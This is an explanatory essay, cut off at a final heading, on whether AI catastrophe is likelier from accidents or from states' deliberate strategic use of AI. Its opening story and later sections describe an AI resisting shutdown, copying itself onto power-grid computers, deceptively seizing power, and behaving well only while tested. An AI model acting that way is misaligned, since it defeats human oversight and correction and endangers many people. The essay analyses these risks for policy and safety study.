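# Accident or deliberate strategy: which is the likelier route to an AI catastrophe?

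## The question and the terms it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to a catastrophe by two broad routes. In the first, an AI system behaves in a way that nobody wanted, and people fail to stop it in time. In the second, the system does what its owners ask and the request itself leads to harm, as when a government uses AI to strike a rival or a leader uses it to take and keep power. The accident view expects most of the danger to come from unwanted behaviour, while the strategic view expects most of it to come from governments and leaders who treat AI as a source of power. The disagreement is partly technical and partly political, and the people on each side often come from different professions.

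Two invented stories show the difference.

In the first, a laboratory builds a system to run data centres. Everyone involved wants it to be safe, and they test it for a year without finding a problem. But training has rewarded the system for uninterrupted service above all else, and a shutdown is an interruption. When engineers try to switch it off for a routine update, the system blocks the command and copies itself to the computers that control the regional power grid, since the data centres run on that power. Engineers in other countries cut lines to isolate it. It reroutes current around the cuts, and the overloads burn out large transformers, which take years to replace. By the end of the month, the grids of three continents have failed. Over the next two years, a billion people die of hunger, bad water and untreated disease.

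In the second story, a government owns a system with no such flaw. Its officers order the system to find and disable a rival's nuclear missiles in a single night, before the rival can finish a comparable system. By morning, nine in ten of those missiles are useless. The rival's commanders see what is happening and launch the rest, set to explode high above the attacker and its allies, where the electromagnetic pulse burns out transformers. The attacker retaliates the same way. The power grids of the same three continents fail, and over two years a billion people die of the same causes.

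The same number of people die in both stories, but the catastrophes could have been prevented at different points. A better test, or a training method that did not penalise shutdown, would have prevented the first. In the second, the engineering was already good, and only a different decision by one of the governments, or an earlier agreement between them, would have helped.

News coverage draws a similar distinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, describes two paths that worry experts: people weaponising very powerful AI, and people losing control of it. Axios mostly associates the first path with "bad actors" using biological or chemical weapons, who are rather different from a government with a war plan. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the dangers more finely, by whether their cause is intentional,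 structural, accidental or internal to the AI system.

### Terms

Both stories involve a billion deaths, which is above the usual threshold for a catastrophe. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2023), a summary of about 5,000 forecasts, defines a catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years, or a little over 800 million deaths at today's population. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a looser test, which counts a risk as catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of people across much of the world. It classes the 1918 influenza pandemic as a catastrophe, but the pandemic would fail the stricter test because its 50 to 100 million deaths were well under a tenth of humanity. Deaths are easier to count than effects, so the stricter test is better for comparing two routes to disaster.

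Extinction is a much higher bar. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the word in its strict biological sense: no living human remains. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors, and each of the two stories leaves about seven billion of them. Existential risk is a broader term. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, including a permanent dystopia. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would qualify even if it killed few people, but a count of deaths would miss it. This omission matters because a government or leader might use AI to establish permanent rule by one group.

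The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives standard definitions for most of the technical terms. The report is a survey of the science by over 100 experts and grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, so the term covers different systems each year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that equals or beats people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

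Alignment is an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions and values. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its developers or users intended. Misalignment can arise without any obvious mistake. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fitted the training but wasn't the one they intended.

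Alignment depends on whose intentions count, and Bengio and colleagues allow several answers, from the developer's to those of society as a whole. The system in the second story matched its officers' intentions perfectly but was about as misaligned as a system can be with the interests of everyone else. From here on, alignment means alignment with developers and users unless a writer specifies somebody else.

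Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, so a merely erratic system would qualify. To compare claims about how near loss of control is, readers need to know which definition each claim uses.

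Most writers class loss of control as an accident, but somebody could also cause it deliberately by building or instructing a system to escape human control, out of malice or from a belief that people ought to have less control over AI. Bengio and colleagues discuss both motives. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* limits itself to "unintentional" loss of control, meaning that people did not intend the outcome, whatever the AI system was pursuing. Loss of control can also happen passively, without any system defying people. They hand over one important decision after another, because competitors are doing it or because the results look good, until they no longer govern much. Permanent loss of control does not always mean mass death. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the outcomes would vary in severity and need not end in extinction, though the likely range it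 gives runs from dystopian futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor, whether a state, a company or an AI system, to overpower all others. A reference entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, adds that the required lead changes over time, because a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction. The government in the second story had an enormous lead and disabled nine-tenths of an arsenal, but it lacked a decisive strategic advantage because the remaining tenth was enough to ruin it.

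### Where the two views come from

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, worried about machines that people could not control. The accident view took its present form in the AI safety literature of the 2010s, when a small group of researchers tried to specify what could go wrong. They had not yet agreed on a name for the remedy. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists some of the proposed names, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Friendliness" and Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox's "AI safety engineering", and uses "safe AI" itself.

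The best-known book of the period, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), centers on a comparison with gorillas. Their fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, and humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. People have the advantage of moving first, so their survival depends on whether they can set the starting conditions well enough. *A Model of Pathways* lays the danger out in steps for risk analysts. People create a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves its own hardware or software, and each version is more intelligent than the last. In the final step, a superintelligence itself acts, using its decisive strategic advantage to cause a global catastrophe.

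The strategic view grew out of international relations and defence policy, where scholars and planners had argued since the early Cold War about deterrence, arms races and wars that start by mistake. They saw AI as another technology that might upset the balance between armed states. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, is a typical example. It treats the probability of accidents as one of several assumptions, alongside regime type and the pace of technological progress, and argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will shape nuclear risk more than the technology does.

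More recent work in this tradition takes AGI seriously. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), specialists in AI, international relations and national security debate whether the greatest risk lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race towards it, and whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. They agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI.

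Writers on AI safety often assume that an AI system's builders mean well and ask whether it will do what they want, while writers on strategy often assume that the system works and ask what its owners will do with it. Both assumptions are convenient simplifications, and much of the argument between the two groups is about how much each one leaves out.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Current AI systems are very capable, but unevenly so. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. By then it had also helped solve long-open mathematical problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged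 AGI*, calls that model "almost" AGI, meaning that it is nearly as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, though it still falls well behind people in some areas. These weaknesses show in ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top models earned 65% of the marks on average. In a later round that included Fable 5.2, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Dangerous skills also spread quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best freely downloadable models only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of that time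 posed no immediate risk of loss of control, chiefly because they failed at long tasks, but the leading models described here are all newer.

### Why the answer matters

People who think accidents are the larger danger will want to fund technical work. Bengio and colleagues list several kinds, including interpretability (examining a model's internal workings for signs of trouble), using some AI systems to oversee others, and monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

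Someone more worried about states will have a different list. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay on American policy, argues for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. To make the threat credible, the United States would expand its capacity for cyberattack and watch foreign AI programmes more closely. It would also tighten export controls on AI chips, treating the chips more like uranium. The same worry can also lead to other policies. The roundtable on strategic stability looks to confidence-building measures, the arrangements by which Cold War rivals tried to avoid wars that neither wanted.

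Money for protection is limited, so it matters which danger it goes to. According to Bengio and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute had by early 2026 awarded seed grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects to safeguard societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation had pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience to AI. Both figures are small compared with the $500 billion pledged for a single data-centre programme, OpenAI's Stargate. People are harder to redirect than money. The neural-network specialists who debug training runs and the diplomats who work on verifying arms agreements cannot easily do each other's jobs, so a field that has recruited for one danger for ten years will be slow to turn to the other.

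Political attention is limited as well. Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park, in Seoul, in Paris and in India, and those meetings produced a scientific survey, the *International AI Safety Report*. Its chapters on risk range from fraud and cyberattacks to loss of control and the labour market, but none is about war between states.

Some measures also reduce one danger while worsening the other. Successful alignment research would have prevented the catastrophe in the first story, but it would have made the weapon in the second more reliable. A credible threat of sabotage might have deterred the government in the second story from attempting its strike. That threat would not have fixed the flaw in the training in the first story, and a laboratory that feared sabotage might have tested its system for less than a year.

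## What makes a catastrophe an accident

People usually call a disaster an accident when nobody meant it to happen. This definition is easy to apply to a dropped plate, but harder to apply to an AI system whose makers released it early because a rival was close behind, or to a war that grew out of a small attack. It is hardest to apply when the AI system itself planned the harm. Any comparison of the two routes depends on how these cases are classified, and reclassifying one or two could reverse the result.

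### The last step in a chain

Writers on AI policy early on divided the risks into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) called this the prevailing approach. It described accident risk as the risk of harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act out of malice, as with a faked video meant to disrupt politics. People who worry about accidents try to make systems easier to understand and less likely to fail badly in new circumstances, while those who worry about misuse try to keep dangerous tools and findings away from people who would abuse them.

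Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both halves cover only the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. The chain is often much longer, and an earlier link may be easier to change. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

They also make the objection by asking what would happen if one person were different. Someone thinking about misuse imagines changing a malicious person's motives or access, while someone thinking about accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In many situations neither change would reduce the danger much, because the next person in the same position would face the same pressures. From here on, "structural risk" means risk that comes from incentives and surroundings and would remain even if any one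 actor behaved better.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, presents structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate kind of risk. On that reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how much incentives contributed to a particular danger. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) similarly treats accidents and misuse as the nearer risks, shaped by a larger social and technical system.

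### Railways and brakes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical case is the European railway network before the First World War. Railway schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the case shows a possibility that neither definition covers. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but they made delay more dangerous, so even a cautious government had reason to mobilise first.

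AI could change a crisis in the same way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this AI's effect on structure. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to hit back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, a government that wanted only to defend itself might still feel pressure to strike early. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They also give peaceful examples. AI might favour large companies and so produce monopolies, or make personal data cheaper to collect and so erode privacy.

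Structural forces such as competition and career pressure also shape how people build and release AI systems, so a disaster that looks like a plain technical failure may have begun with those forces. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a car crash.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched that off whenever its software was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Uber relied on a human operator in the driver's seat to step in. Fortune (2018) reported these preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. Before that, commentators had blamed the car's vision system.

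Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing early the next year, traced the decision to pressure on the engineers. By their account, the engineers feared that over-sensitive brakes would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

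The board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), complicates Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account that the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. The board found that Uber's software did detect her 5.6 seconds before impact, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The early suspicion of the vision system was therefore partly right. Engineers had also programmed the software to hold back any planned braking for a full second so that the car would not react violently to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

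The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly, and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is doing the work. The board attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed weak oversight by Arizona's transport department and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired as contributing factors.

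The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. By the strict definition, Herzberg's death was not a structural harm, because one person behaving better could have prevented it. The danger to other pedestrians was closer to structural, because replacing one distracted operator would not have changed the software, the disabled automatic braking or the company's habits. After the crash, Uber re-enabled Volvo's automatic braking for when its own software was driving.

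### Who gets the blame

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the word "accident". In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), he argues that the word absolves people who build and release a dangerous technology. He says they should have known better, and he thinks some of them almost certainly would have. In his view, neither good intentions nor a failure to predict the exact fault would excuse them. He thinks "misuse" is just as misleading, because it suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, and almost nobody wants that. He expects the danger to come from people who are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

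Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied beneath the post that people do blame firms for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX airliners. He thought the word "structural" excuses everyone instead, because it suggests that the arrangements were at fault rather than any particular person or organisation. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but kept his main objection. He answered that people who hear "accident" will think developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers towards less caution.

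The word "accident" has different connotations in different fields. Olivier Coutu wrote in the same discussion that people in road safety are moving away from it because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger objected to the harsher word "recklessness" because a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was meant for someone else.

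Shah seems right that calling something an accident doesn't stop an inquiry from finding fault. But Krueger seems right about the remedy, because the word can lead investigators to look no further than the engineers. The NTSB avoids both problems by separating cause from blame. Its rules forbid it to assign fault, yet it still traced the Tempe crash to how Uber ran its testing.

Krueger's preferred term, "structural", has a difficulty too. He estimates that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, but the primer he recommends, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argues against estimating such a share. One of its authors later came to the simpler view that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a disaster misuse if it was mostly malice, an accident if it was mostly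 incompetence and structural if it was mostly incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean. The Tempe crash involved no malice, but people could argue for a long time about the proportions of incompetence and incentives.

### Finer divisions

Hendrycks and colleagues use four causes instead of two. Malicious use is the intentional cause, and their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. An AI race is the structural cause, in which competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems although this is in no one's interest. Organisational risk is the accidental cause, and their examples include the Chernobyl and space shuttle *Challenger* disasters, in which organisations with weak safety habits ran complicated technology. Rogue AI is the internal cause, because the danger comes from the AI system's goals.

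This division separates a laboratory that carelessly leaks a dangerous model from an AI system that schemes against its makers. Both would be accidents under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definitions. But the four causes act at different stages. Hendrycks and colleagues call all of them proximate, meaning close to the harm, yet a race causes harm only when someone in it does something dangerous. In one of their own examples, racing companies spend less on information security, a system leaks, and a malicious person gets hold of it. That disaster has structural, accidental and intentional causes, so classifying it under any one of them means choosing which to emphasize.

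Shah's later paper with Irpan, Dafoe and others, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), mostly avoids the word "accident". It sorts dangers partly by who has bad intent, because defences against an adversary differ from defences against a fault. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake has no adversary. For example, an AI system running a power grid might burn out a line because it didn't know that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from many people, organisations or systems interacting, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues think that severe harm is significantly less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, since ordinary safety engineering already copes well with faults. They make a partial exception for military uses,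 where competition could push people to deploy a system despite the risk.

Shah and colleagues count harm as misuse only if a user acts against the developer's intent, which excludes most of what the strategic view is about. A government that builds its own system and attacks a rival with it is both developer and user, so the attack isn't misuse. It isn't a mistake or a case of misalignment either, because the system did what its makers wanted. It also isn't a structural risk, a category they reserve for harms that no human or AI intends. Their four areas suit a company such as Google DeepMind, where they work, because a company has to worry about what its customers will do. They do state that the four areas are not exhaustive.

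Writers who do include war disagree about how to classify it. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, counts it as misuse because human decisions are the main cause. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, rates geopolitical risk as unintentional, imagining an AI race that raises tension until a minor event sets off a war. Byrnes, in his exchange with Krueger, imagined generals in two countries who each tell an AI system to win, and everyone dies. He called that neither an accident nor misuse. All three could be describing the same war. Martin classifies it by the decisions that led to it, Chin classifies it by the outcome, and Byrnes notices that the decisions and the outcome don't match.

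### Three questions

Asking about the act and the harm separately removes much of this disagreement. Critch and Russell (2023) do something similar with a decision tree in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies. If a unified group was responsible for the technology, they ask whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they meant to harm anyone. When creators foresaw harm and went ahead without wanting it, Critch and Russell call this "willful indifference", a category missing from any scheme with only accidents and malice. The tree concentrates on the creators of a technology, though, and in a war the commanders' intentions may matter more.

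A simpler test can be put to anyone in the chain:

1. Did a person intend the act that did the damage?
2. Did that person intend the harm?
3. Did the people responsible know of the risk?

The act here is whatever directly caused the damage, such as a missile launch or an AI system's seizure of a power grid. Releasing the system months earlier was also intentional, but only in a loose sense that covers nearly everything people do with technology.

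Only five of the eight possible sets of answers to the three yes-or-no questions make sense. Anyone who intends a harm must also intend an act that causes it and know that the harm could follow, so a yes to the second question requires a yes to the other two. In everyday speech, a pure accident gets three noes and a fully deliberate catastrophe gets three yeses. Many of the disasters that people fear from AI fall between these two, in one of the other three sets.

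| Case | Did people intend the act? | Did they intend the harm? | Did they know of the risk? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere engineering mistake | No | No | No | Accident |
| A known risk run to beat a rival | No | No | Yes | Accident |
| A limited strike that grows into a general war | Yes | Only a small part of it | Usually | Deliberate strategic action |
| A misaligned AI's planned takeover | No, but the AI did | No, but the AI may have | Sometimes | Accident |

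In the story of the failed data-centre system, the builders made a sincere engineering mistake, because they did not know that the system would resist being switched off. But the answer to the third question depends on how precisely one describes the risk. The builders did not know about the specific flaw, but researchers had warned for decades about the general danger that machines might escape human control. Krueger would not excuse the builders for failing to foresee the details.

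A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the degrees of fault that the law applies to such cases. The most serious is intent, followed by oblique intent, where someone knows a side effect will follow, and recklessness, where someone knows it might. Negligence covers a risk that someone should have known about, and "accident" covers only what nobody could have been expected to know. By that standard, the builders may have been negligent, depending on whether a competent laboratory would have looked for the flaw.

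The answer to the third question can also change while the act stays the same. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and air conditioners, and the appliances worked as intended. According to Chin, scientists proposed in 1974 that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. A manufacturer using CFCs in 1970 didn't know about the danger, but by 1980 could have read about it.

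The data-centre story becomes a case of knowingly taking a risk to beat a rival if testers find signs of resistance to shutdown and the director releases the system anyway because a competitor is a month behind. Nobody wants the system to seize the grid, so the seizure is still unintended, but the director has knowingly risked other people's lives. Officials can foresee such choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons carry a significant risk of accidents but still thought the United States might adopt them if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed. Krueger's complaint is strongest in cases like this, because "accident" accurately describes the system's behaviour but greatly understates the responsibility of the person who released it.

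In the story of the night attack on a rival's missiles, a limited strike grows into a general war. The attacking officers struck deliberately, to disable the missiles. They didn't want a billion people to die, though they must have known that some missiles might survive and that the rival might launch them. A catastrophe that begins with a deliberate attack can therefore end in harm the attacker never wanted. The rival's commanders, however, did intend to burn out the transformers, so the test has to be applied to each decision separately. Someone who looked only at the last decision would see deliberate retaliation and miss the strike that provoked it.

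### When the AI system intends the harm

Whether a planned AI takeover is an accident depends on whose intent counts, because the makers did not intend it but the AI system did. Shah and colleagues include deliberateness in their definition of deceptive alignment, the danger that worries them most. A deceptively aligned system pursues a long-term goal that it knows differs from what people want, and it deliberately takes power away from people to reach that goal.

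Shah and colleagues use "knows" in a broad sense. A system counts as knowing if the reason for its harmful behaviour is present in the system or its training, where researchers could in principle find it, even if the system could not put it into words. The definition does not depend on whether the system is conscious. Chin avoids the issue by rating the intent behind a sudden AI takeover as "variable", arguing that a system needs only enough competence to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe.

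Another solution is to record who acted separately from whether they meant it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) do this in *The AI Risk Repository*, for a database that has grown to 1,725 risks drawn from 74 documents. Among the risks they could classify, they attribute 42% to AI systems and 38% to people. They class 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and the source left the intention unclear for nearly a third. These figures count entries in other people's lists, so they don't show which dangers are likelier. But the method can class a harm as both intentional and caused by an AI system, which a single choice between accident and misuse does not allow.

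From here on, a takeover by a misaligned AI counts as an accident, and deliberate strategic action means action by people. Martin makes the same distinction between misuse risks, which come from human decisions, and accident risks, such as a takeover by a power-seeking AI. The distinction matters because people want to know which human failure to prevent, and in a takeover that failure was building a system that did not do what its makers intended.

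In Bensinger's example, a general who wants to be dictator orders an AI system to seize the country for him, but the system seizes it for its own purposes. Bensinger calls this an accident because what someone wants to do with an AI system makes no difference if the system will not do it. If the system had obeyed, the coup would have been deliberate strategic action. An extremist who deliberately released a dangerous system would be misusing it, but this would count as strategic action only if he belonged to an organised group trying to gain or keep power.

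The rule has a drawback, because "accident" can suggest the wrong precautions. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that oil spills and nuclear contamination are hard to clean up but do not resist cleanup, whereas a rogue AI might make backup copies of itself in case someone tried to turn it off. Shah and colleagues therefore borrow from computer security and treat a possibly misaligned system as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. A year of testing can catch many ordinary faults, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that can recognise a test and behave well until the test ends.

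Some disasters fit neither route. Critch and Russell describe the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. No company planned the crash, and no single faulty algorithm explains it. A slow transfer of important decisions from people to AI systems could go wrong in a similar way, and it counts here as structural risk.

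Other disasters involve both routes. A government that orders the hurried release of an AI system to beat a rival is acting deliberately and strategically. If the system then escapes the government's control and causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe counts as an accident, and the order is one of its causes.

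## What it means for a state to treat AI as a strategic asset

The strategic view assumes that governments will value advanced AI enough to order its hurried release, and that they will try to secure it for themselves and keep it from rivals, as they have done with oil and aircraft engines. The actions of the United States and China offer a way to test this assumption, but the test first needs a definition of "strategic", because officials have used the word very loosely.

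### A formula for strategic assets

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer one. Dafoe also co-wrote the essay on structural risk, and here he and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding ask which goods and technologies deserve attention from the highest levels of a state. Their answer is a rough formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the people making the decision, so, left alone, they do too much or too little of something. For example, a company that pays for basic research captures only part of the benefit, so it does less research than is best for the country. Nationalisation is the extent to which the externality favours one nation over its rivals. In this formula, the word does not refer to state ownership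 of companies.

Because the factors multiply, a strategic asset needs all of them. Suppose each factor ranges from 0 to 1. An asset with 0.9 for importance, 0.9 for externality and 0.1 for nationalisation scores 0.081, while an asset with 0.5 for all three scores 0.125. If the factors were added instead, the first asset would score higher, 1.9 to 1.5.

An asset is "strategic" in this sense if it needs more state attention than it would otherwise get, so some very important or powerful things do not qualify. Infantry platoons need the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it needs no special attention from a head of government. ITER, the 35-nation fusion project, faces enormous barriers that no single firm would overcome, but many countries will share its results. Even nuclear weapons may rank low by this measure, since governments already take their full costs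 and benefits into account.

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways the externality can arise. One is the cumulative logic, in which experience and scale build up until newcomers can hardly enter the market. Aircraft engines cost so much to develop, and take so long to learn to make, that China's defence firms still lagged behind the leading producers despite government support. Such know-how can also be hard to steal. The knowledge needed to build a stealth fighter is spread across a whole organisation, so a rival could not get it from blueprints or even by kidnapping engineers.

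The infrastructure logic covers technologies whose benefits spread across an economy or a military. Railways were one such technology for the United States in the nineteenth century. Radar might have been one for Germany, but the navy, which had an early lead in the 1930s, told the air force nothing about its work. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but no fighters went up to meet it.

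The dependency logic applies when a country needs something, has few substitutes and could lose its supply. Germany made explosives from nitrates, and Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, so the British naval blockade in the First World War severely disrupted German munitions production. Oil fits all three logics, but the logics can also conflict, as they did when Churchill was deciding whether to convert the British navy from coal to oil. Oil would make the ships faster and extend their range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import its oil from distant countries.

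Governments often misjudge which assets are strategic. In 1986 American officials designated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many of the tools were standard models made in several countries, and the limits held back new European suppliers who were reducing America's dependence on Japan. Defence planners also overlooked rayon until November 1988, when Avtex, a clothing company and the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. The remaining stock would have run out before officials could certify another source, so they negotiated a deal to keep the company open.

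Ding and Dafoe want to help leaders choose well, but they don't predict that leaders will. So whether AI is a strategic asset is a separate question from whether states treat it as one.

### Chips, weights, staff and models

"AI" is too broad a label to score, as "machine tools" was. It covers at least four assets a government could try to secure: chips, model weights, research staff and finished frontier models.

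Ding and Dafoe find all three logics in chips. Few firms can afford to keep up with each new generation, better chips improve products throughout the electronics industry, and a small group of factories makes the chips in military aircraft and radar. Nationalisation is also high, because chips are physical goods that customs officers can stop at a border. Although chips are clearly strategic, it is harder to tell which policy towards them is best. American firms held about half of the world market for chip-making equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell that equipment to China exploits China's dependence, but it also lets European and Japanese makers take the lost sales and build an advantage of their own.

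Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Together with the model's design, they make up the whole working system, so a thief who copies them gets the result of an expensive training run for almost nothing. A laboratory that loses its weights loses business, while its country may lose a lead over a rival. The laboratory therefore has reason to spend less on security than the country would like. A leading model's secret weights are strategic only until someone publishes or matches them. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Published weights resemble papers in basic science, which Ding and Dafoe rate as important and full of spillovers but not strategic, because everyone can use them.

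Research staff are harder to score. Ding and Dafoe suggest that their theory could cover skilled people, since a country that attracts a trained scientist gets an education that another country paid for. Companies also undervalue training, because the staff they train can leave for a competitor. But a researcher who leaves takes only part of a laboratory's knowledge, and the stealth-fighter example suggests that the rest may not be transferable. A team of several dozen people who have trained a frontier model together is probably a strategic asset. Most individual researchers are not, though a few may be.

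Frontier models score high on importance, particularly for hacking and for finding flaws in software. They also have large externalities, because a model that helps someone attack a hospital harms people who never bought it. Their score on nationalisation is doubtful, because companies sell access worldwide, so foreign customers get many of the benefits, and competitors, including the makers of freely downloadable models, soon catch up. A frontier model is most strategic before its release, when only one company and perhaps one government can use it, and becomes less so as others reach the same level.

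### American controls on chips and a proposed Manhattan Project

A government can treat AI as a strategic asset without owning a laboratory. It might pay for what companies underfund, deny AI to rivals, protect its own supply, or claim a say in who uses it.

The United States has done most of these things with chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and limited the help Americans could give advanced Chinese chip factories. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the American chipmaker Intel. But that December President Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. One could defend these sales on the cumulative logic, since they pay for the next generation of chips, but by taking a share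 of each sale the government is also treating chips as a source of income.

Proposals for AI itself have gone much further than policy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body whose advice does not bind Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the industry's supplies the highest priority rating used for defence orders. A year later Trump made the same comparison for the Genesis Mission, but that programme uses the Energy Department's supercomputers and data to speed up science with AI, which is much less ambitious than a state project to build AGI. The commission's report shows that some official advisers think the United States should race to acquire AGI, but it is much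 weaker evidence of what the government will do.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

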